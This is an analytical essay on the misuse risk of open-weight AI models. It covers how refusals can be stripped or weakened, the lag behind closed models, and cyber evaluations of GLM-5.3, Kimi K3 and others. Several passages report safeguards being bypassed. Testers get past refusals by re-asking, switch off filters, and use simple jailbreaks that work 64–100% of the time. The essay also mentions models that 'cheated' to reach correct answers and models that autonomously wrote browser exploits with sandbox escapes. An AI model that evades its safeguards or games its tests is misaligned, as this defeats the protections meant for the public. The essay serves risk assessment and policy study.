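The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says developers can still slow a model's spread by withdrawing it from download, especially if they provide a safer replacement that soon makes it obsolete. The effect depends on how quickly they act. The GLM-5.3 weights appeared on 25 August, according to noze, though KIberblick gave 28 August, the date Z.ai had promised. By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads. Many of those were probably automatic or repeated, but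 even a few hundred independent copies would be more than enough to keep the model in circulation.

Refusals trained into a model remain when someone downloads its weights, but the UK AI Security Institute says people can remove them quickly and cheaply. Filters released with the weights are even easier to disable because they are separate programs. The institute still thinks the filters are worth including, because they prevent accidents and stop users who don't know how to disable them.

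Users can also weaken refusals without meaning to. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless examples made models less safe. A small company that adapts an open-weight model for its customers may therefore unknowingly offer a service with weaker protections than the original model had.

### Closed models' safeguards also fail

Advocates of open weights reply that these controls are weaker than they sound. Zhang accepts that no single safeguard has proven sufficient, which is why developers combine several and hope that one will catch what another misses. If Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns is right, the company couldn't keep out competitors that made millions of requests, so it is unlikely to keep out every criminal.

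Closed models also enable misuse, but a download removes the provider's ability to interrupt it. That safeguard can be worth having even if it often fails. Suppose a harmful project takes 12 weeks, and each week the provider has a 10% chance of noticing the user and closing his account. The chance that he finishes undisturbed is 0.9¹², or about 28%. If he runs the same model himself, no provider can interrupt him.

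That calculation assumes that losing an account ends the project. If he can open another within an hour, a ban hardly matters, and the closed model is nearly as useful to him as a download. But some people can replace accounts more easily than others. The companies that Anthropic accused allegedly got theirs in bulk through resellers, while a novice who pays with his own bank card would have much more trouble getting a new one. He may also give up after a warning, or never start because he expects the provider to catch him.

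Closed safeguards therefore work best against people with few resources, who also can't train a model themselves. The difference between a closed model and a download is smaller for a state agency with many false identities. It can be large in practice for people in between, such as the offenders in IWF's research, who had both kinds of service available and warned one another away from the monitored one.

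### Later methods can improve weights that are already public

People can combine a published training method with a model's released weights. A new method is most useful to someone who already has a good base model. After a release, people keep learning what they can do with the weights, even though the weights themselves don't change.

GLM-5.3 is a clear example. It shares its base model with GLM-5.2, which was already public. Its model card lists 753 billion parameters, while Z.ai's official figure for the model family is 744 billion and its co-founder Tang Jie gave 743 billion, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* (2026). SemiAnalysis counted the parameters in the published GLM-5.2 files and got 753.3 billion, so the card's figure is the best guide to what people download.

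On Z.ai's own tests, two months of further post-training produced these changes:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| AutomationBench (automating office work) | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 |

Outside testing gave similar results. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, 7 points above GLM-5.2 and level with Kimi K3. GLM-5.3's scores for attacking software rose even faster than the scores in the table.

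Z.ai achieved this by training the model in a larger and more varied set of practice environments than it had used for GLM-5.2. Many of these environments were built to resemble long stretches of real engineering work. In one, the model had to find out why a training program had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the results were as good as before. Z.ai needed more environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and scored the attempts. Before Z.ai accepted a grader's verdicts, the grader had to approve a correct solution and reject an unfinished one.

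An outsider who wanted to do the same to GLM-5.2 could have used some of the same software, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Z.ai built its training system on two open-source tools. The environments and computing power would have been harder to get. Z.ai hasn't published what this round of training cost, but it was surely far cheaper than starting from scratch. Smaller teams may be able to build the environments by using agents to create practice tasks. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have improved existing models in a similar way.

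A test on the day of release can therefore understate later risk. A test of GLM-5.2 in June would have measured what the model could do then, when its base model could still learn much more. A worst-case fine-tuning test gives a better estimate, because the developer tries to bring out dangerous skills before others can. But the developer can use only methods it knows, and it may spend less effort than attackers do over the following year. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian parliamentarians in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

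Releasing weights also helps training methods develop, because more people can work out how to improve a good model when they have its weights. Most of the groups that reproduced DeepSeek's reasoning method did so on Qwen's published weights, and Feng and Bertoncini found that the improvements they made for Kimi K3 also helped them train other models.

Later improvements don't always add to a release's marginal risk, because they can raise the baseline too. Take the petty criminals again, with 200 attempts a month. Suppose a new open-weight model raises their success rate from 1.2% to 1.6%, and no equivalent will appear for 12 months. A test at release would predict 0.8 extra incidents a month, or 9.6 in all. If somebody uses a new method after four months to produce an improved copy of the model, and the success rate rises to 2%, the total becomes 4 × 0.8 + 8 × 1.6 = 16. But if another company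 uses the same method to train and publish a model as good as the improved copy at the same time, and would have done so without the original release, that release adds no incidents after the first four months, and its total is 3.2.

The second case is common now because several companies keep publishing stronger models, and the first becomes more likely if they stop. Even then, earlier releases such as GLM-5.2 limit what a developer can achieve by withholding its next model, at least against attackers with the money and skill to train those releases further.

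## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model scored about as well as the best closed model of three months earlier. The size of this lag depends on which tests people use and how they calculate it, and even an exact figure would not measure what a release adds. So although the short lag seems to support the view that withholding weights achieves little, because similar skills soon become available to download anyway, it does not establish it.

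### Calculating a lag

To calculate a lag, an analyst takes the score of the best open-weight model, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the days since that model's release:

> lag on day t = t − first day on which a closed model scored at least as high as the best open-weight model available on day t

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November:

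> 1 September to 4 November = 64 days
>
> 1 September to 3 December = 93 days

The lag grew by a day every day because nobody published a stronger open-weight model. When somebody does, the lag drops at once. Figures from release days therefore show the lag at its lowest, and an average over all days is higher.

For misuse, the right date to count to is the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, because Moonshot AI controlled access to the model until then. Counting to October, when the company began selling access, would give a shorter lag.

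By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models when its weights came out in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. It scores 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Raschka adds that companies may have reached any of these scores earlier with models they kept private.

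### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI averages over many models and many tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model an ability score and each test two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the idea, which comes from the statistics of exams. In its usual form, the expected score is:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

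A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A test's slope is how sharply scores rise with ability, so a test with a steep slope separates models of similar strength well. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This method can place a model on the scale even if it hasn't taken every test, and success on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one.

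In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each level of ability, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach that level, then averaged the results. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

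In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. This time it averaged daily lags. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it measured the time back to the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

To decide what counts as significantly better, Epoch AI resampled its test scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

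The choice of rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026. Its ability score was 151.6, against 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. The uncertainty on each score spans about 11 points, so the two-point difference could easily be noise. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the strict rule but very likely had under the generous one.

The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four isn't good evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. Four months is well inside the first estimate's confidence interval, and the two averages cover different periods and weight them differently.

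Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag, about 4.4 months, by fitting trends to different data. It uses estimates from the research group METR of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla also found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they should manage tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open-weight models. If the best closed model handles 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight one would handle tasks of about seven hours.

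Open-weight models lag further behind on tests that developers can't see in advance. An analysis posted on an online forum in about May 2026 covered 17 tests, nine with public questions and eight with private or partly private ones. It set score thresholds roughly five percentage points apart on each test and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossing each one. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the others.

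The most likely reason open-weight models trail further on private tests is that their developers train more heavily for well-known ones, either on purpose or because the questions end up in the training data. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short. But private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some questions from one of the private mathematics tests, which could have made closed models look better than they were.

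### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber study

For misuse, a lag in a dangerous skill matters more than a lag in general ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with earlier closed ones.

The first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding flaws in software, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites or breaking codes. AISI has 96 such tasks but used the 70 that it could compare with older results. It rates them by the experience a person would need:

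| Level | Typical experience in cybersecurity | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | little, but a technical background | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | more than 10 years | 8 |

Each model got five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI ran all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

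The second part tested whether the models could carry out a long attack by themselves. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which an attacker has to complete a chain of steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model generally made ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

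GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyber tasks even when it was new. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

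AISI combined the two parts and put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices. The right-hand column below covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | 100-million-token network run | Average cost per narrow task |
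|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |

An attacker could run DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. AISI gave every model the same number of attempts, so its estimate of the lag may understate what a cheap model can do for someone with a fixed budget. But AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, and actual costs may differ from the advertised prices.

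DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when it involved reverse engineering a program, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them, and because a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-protected company. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

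In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. At the time of the study, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, and AISI said it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would reproduce them.

Later tests give a partial answer. On 16 October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 at the level of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, using a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber skills. This doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 was worse than GLM-5.2, because the tests were different and an open-weight model can improve a lot while its lag grows if closed models have just made a big jump.

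In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model released in June, four to five months before Kimi's weights came out. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. But the models anyone could download had become considerably more skilled, which matters more to potential victims than the lag does.

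### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3 is a good example because people have measured its lag in several ways. Raschka measured it up to the day the weights came out, while scaling01 measured it up to Moonshot AI's announcement on 16 July.

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, fitted trends | 2.9 months |
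| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on release of the weights | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest closed models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted trends | 6.1 months |

Most of the difference comes from what each index tests. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is strong in both. Epoch AI's index also covers difficult mathematics, where Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The Epoch figures rest on a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from the first test results.

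The estimated lag also depends on how analysts count it. Models come out weeks or months apart, so an open-weight model usually scores between two closed ones, and an analyst can count the lag from either. The fitted trends avoid this choice by drawing smooth lines through many models, but they can miss a sudden change of pace.

General indexes don't reliably measure particular dangerous skills. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's index, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on a test of cyberattack skills on which top American models averaged 76.2%. Moonshot AI's announcement listed 35 tests, none of them on cyber, biology or chemistry. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

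Comparing models across years is also difficult because tests become too easy. Cloutier and colleagues judge the open-weight models of 2023 on the tests that mattered then, many of them made up of simple questions. Once all the leading models answer nearly everything correctly, a test can no longer separate them. Firms then replace it with a harder one, and the new scores are hard to compare with the old. Even among current tests, rankings depend on which ones are included. Willison notes that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points at its launch, two more than Claude Fable 5.1, whereas the two models are equal on Raschka's chart.

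### How long until open models reach today's frontier

All these figures measure how long ago closed models could do what open-weight models can do now. That lag can be very different from the time open-weight models will take to match today's closed models, which is what someone preparing to deal with misuse wants to know.

If an open-weight model had scored 160 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, it would have been five months behind Claude Fable 5, which reached that score in June. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by November. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot AI's models were gaining about 13.8 points a year. At that rate, the open-weight model would need about another year to reach 174. When closed models improve faster, the time since they reached an open-weight model's current score can stay short while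 the time it needs to reach their latest score grows.

Until an open-weight model matches a given closed model, the lag between them can only be forecast. In July, scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and predicted that they would match Mythos Preview's general ability in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Extending Moonshot AI's trend instead gave a lag of 8.6 months, with a likely range of 7 to 10.6. Mythos Preview's score was also an estimate, because Epoch AI had not rated the model.

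Moonshot AI may have been faster than that, at least in cyber skills. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a later Mythos model on AISI's cyber ranges. It became available to download on 4 November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview was announced and three days before the earliest date in the range.

Longer forecasts are even less certain. Trend lines from scaling01 show Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but the same method applied to Epoch AI's index shows them never catching up.

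### What a lag does and does not show

The lag between open and closed models measures how long ago a closed company reached the open model's level. The formula for extra harm instead uses the number of months until attackers would have had an equivalent model without the release, which mostly depends on when somebody else would publish one.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when Moonshot AI released its weights. How much sooner the release gave petty criminals access to a model that good depends on when another company would have independently published an equally good one, not on the 64-day lag. They would have gained only one day if another company had done so the next day, but up to two years if nobody else would have done so for two years.

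The lag may be short because several companies learn new methods quickly and all publish their models, in which case any one release adds little. It may also be short because a single, unusually good company publishes everything, and then that company's releases add a lot. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led Ergo by 14 points on Raschka's index. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, the measured lag that day could have been as long as 177 days instead of 93.

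The lag also has several causes, so a lag of four months is not evidence that training methods take four months to spread. Developers of open-weight models may catch up because a method has spread, but also because they distilled a closed model, bought more chips or worked well. DeepSeek released R1 quickly by switching to reasoning models sooner than many American companies, while Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 by scaling up familiar inputs such as data, tools and training environments. The lag also depends on when a company publishes the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after presenting the model, which lengthened the lag but didn't change what Z.ai knew how to do.

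If a company offers a new capability only through a monitored service, or only to selected defenders, the lag limits how long defenders have to prepare before an open-weight model of similar strength appears. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to trusted organisations. They used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The paper reports that comparable models "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own.

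On that account, the defenders had a little over four and a half months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out in late August. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they don't show that the two models are equally good. The gap is about seven months if we count to Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

Either figure is closer to the maximum protection than to the typical amount. Attackers may get past a closed model's safeguards before an open-weight equivalent exists, and the time that defenders outside the company have to prepare starts only when they can use the model. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, but that did little for anyone else. However, defenders have longer to prepare against attackers who must wait for a model that fits on a home computer.

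A developer of open-weight models can give defenders more time to prepare by withholding its weights, but only until another company releases the weights of an equally good model. If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed and no other open-weight model had matched it by 3 December, defenders would have gained at least the month to that date. A chart of past lags can't show how much more time they would have gained.

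## Evidence from cyberattacks

AISI estimates that open-weight models match the cyber skills of closed models four to seven months later. Determining whether more attacks follow requires both tests of what a released model can do and records of what attackers did once they had it. The tests are much easier to get because anyone can run them on a downloaded model, whereas criminals rarely say which tools they used.

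### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended. In 2026, several testers have used ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, to measure how well AI models write exploits. According to Anthropic's *exploit evals*, earlier benchmarks typically required only a demonstration that a flaw exists, which doesn't show that an attacker could use it to do harm.

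ExploitBench tests AI models on 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model can earn up to 16 points for each flaw, depending on how much control over V8 its exploit gains. The top result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, ran the ExploitBench test on GLM-5.2 in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. On a second test, made up of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and the three closed models solved between 48.4% and 70.5%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

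CAISI wanted these comparisons to measure skill, so it switched off the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic run around their models. Those filters stay on for ordinary customers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks of up to 300 turns each. An attacker whom the filters stop might therefore do better with GLM-5.2 than with a more skilled closed model. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so it treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

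CAISI and UK AISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, days before the weights came out. They updated it on 12 August. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

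Kimi K3 did better at attacking a whole network. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network with a 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way into the network. The simulation had no defenders, however, and its designers had deliberately built in a route for the attack.

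CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which wants American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Its finding that Chinese models trail therefore suits the department's interests. But CAISI publishes its methods, and testers in other countries have since got similar scores for the same models.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 did much better than either of those models on the hardest part of ExploitBench. Z.ai had trained it by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

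Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding known flaws in code (84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym) but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench). In a timed test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit. Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247, so the extra time helped it far more.

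CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It scored about 9.8 out of 16 points, or 61%, on CAISI's ExploitBench test, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). This is higher than the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, but CAISI may have scored the July models differently. The September score counts the best of three tries at each flaw, which raises a model's result.

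Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 later in September. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 (13.7%), according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). If the attempts were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference of ten successes, so a difference of six doesn't show that either model was better.

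Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious users.

Even 64% probably understates how easily a determined user can get GLM-5.3 to help, because it applies to the model with its trained refusals still in place. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) links to two companies that sell access to open-weight models with their refusals removed. Such companies could still choose to monitor their customers.

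Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, because it sells Claude and has built a business on restricting its most dangerous models, and the test makes both Claude and the restrictions look good. But CAISI's scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are also close, which supports Anthropic's claim that the two models are about equally skilled.

Irregular, an AI security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once each and refused none. Irregular had never seen an open-weight model do better. It first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled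 tests, researchers say* (2026).

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code from training. That memory wouldn't help against a company's private software, so these scores may overstate how well the model would do against it, though they may be quite realistic for attacks on widely used open-source programs. Irregular is a security company, and reports of dangerous models bring it business, but this finding makes GLM-5.3 look less impressive.

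### How a test can go wrong

Japan's AI Safety Institute changed its assessment of open-weight models within four weeks. On 2 October, after comparing GLM-5.2 with two Claude models, it reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, which scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2.

The institute looked through the records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for scoring. It changed three settings that control the model's reasoning and how much of that reasoning the model sees again later. 日本時事新聞 gives the new results:

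| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks that reached the top tier (out of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

Reaching the top tier means controlling what V8 executes next, and in seven of GLM-5.3's eight top-tier cases this included arbitrary code execution. The 41 tasks cost about $679, or roughly $17 each. A tester who stopped after the first run would have reported that GLM-5.3 was almost harmless. Attackers can adjust the settings too, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

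The testers' scores on ExploitBench otherwise agree fairly well:

| Model | Weights | CAISI (with UK AISI for Kimi K3) | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21–24% | 21% | – |
| Kimi K3 | open | 32% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 61%, best of three | 52% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38% | 33% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed, vetted users only | 57% | – | – |
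| Claude Mythos 5 | closed, vetted users only | – | – | 78% |

All of these scores have two weaknesses. The security flaws are old enough that the models' training data may have included explanations of them and even finished exploits. The testers also ran V8 by itself, whereas a real browser runs it inside a sandbox, a barrier meant to keep a hijacked component away from the rest of the computer.

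### Turning published fixes into attacks

Epoch AI's October study dealt with both weaknesses. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, so a security fix becomes visible before most users receive it. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of whether GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into attacks on the current version of Firefox.

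GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without a click or a download. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) says the researchers gave the model simple tools, public information and an initial instruction, then left it to work alone. Ament and colleagues put the computing cost of each attack at about $1,000. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site.

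With six versions in 40 days, each was current for a little under a week on average. An attacker who started on release day and needed two days would have had four or five days left before the next version, and longer against people who put off updating.

GLM-5.3 succeeded in all six runs, each time escaping Firefox's sandbox through the same previously unpublished flaw, which it rediscovered from scratch. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, released on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The six successes may make GLM-5.3 look more reliable than it is, because they don't show that it could find another flaw after the fix.

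Epoch AI's researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome and failed. That is a hundred times the $1,000 cost of one successful Firefox attack, so the cost of an attack depends heavily on the target. Epoch AI is a non-profit and doesn't sell a model that competes with Z.ai's.

Closed models could already do similar work. In June, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also write exploits with their safeguards turned off, though fewer. Epoch AI's study is new in that anybody could download the model.

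### From a working exploit to a completed attack

An exploit is only one part of an attack. To do harm with it, someone still has to:

1. find people or organisations that use the vulnerable software;
2. get the exploit to them, which for a browser flaw means luring them to a web page;
3. get past any other defences without setting off alarms;
4. reach something valuable from the first machine, such as customer records or the controls of a network;
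5. make use of it, for example by collecting a ransom, without getting caught.

Anthropic says that writing the exploit used to be the main bottleneck because few people have the skill, though finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, similarly uses the Firefox study to argue that many things have to go right for an attacker.

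A rough calculation suggests that making exploits easier to write helps a skilled gang more than a novice. Suppose an attack needs a working exploit as well as the five steps above, and that each succeeds or fails independently. A novice with a 35% chance at each of the five steps completes them all about 0.5% of the time (0.35⁵). If a model raises the novice's chance of getting a working exploit from 5% to 60%, the overall success rate rises twelvefold, but only from about 0.026% to 0.32%. A gang that manages each of the five steps 90% of the time, and whose chance of a working exploit rises from 40% to 60%, goes from about 24% to 35% overall. The gang's success rate rises by many more percentage points, even though the model improved its exploit-writing far less.

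The numbers are invented, and they are based on the assumption that the model helps only with the exploit. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this assumption is wrong. Criminals already buy access to hacked networks, payment services and attack tools from one another, so most of them aren't held back by any single task. He expects a privately run model to help with many tasks, with one person supervising a team of AI agents that break into a network, stay there and spread. If the model also raised the novice's chance of success at each of the other five steps from 35% to 60%, the novice's overall success rate would reach 0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%.

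GLM-5.3's results on simulated networks support Saxe's argument to some extent, because Irregular's scenarios required the model to carry an attack through several stages. The scenarios didn't include collecting a ransom or hiding from the police.

### Lambert's argument in early October

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Anthropic also warned that the consequences could be severe if such hacking skills spread. By late August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had broadly similar skill at writing exploits. Its release allowed a partial test of these fears.

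On 6 October, about six weeks after the release, Lambert wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. His argument ran roughly as follows:

- People had predicted that a model this capable would do unprecedented damage if its weights became public.
- GLM-5.3 was such a model, and its weights were public.
- There was little public evidence that much had changed.
- So if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked, attacks would have increased, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

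Blog Donweb, summarising the article the next day, said nobody had yet publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert has a stake in this question too, since he has helped build open models and is one of their best-known advocates.

His argument works against the most extreme prediction. If an open-weight model of this kind were enough to cripple public infrastructure within weeks, people would have noticed, whoever was responsible. But the evidence is less informative about smaller increases in crime, for two reasons.

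First, six weeks is a short time. A gang has to hear about the model, set it up, learn what it can do and plan an attack, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens.

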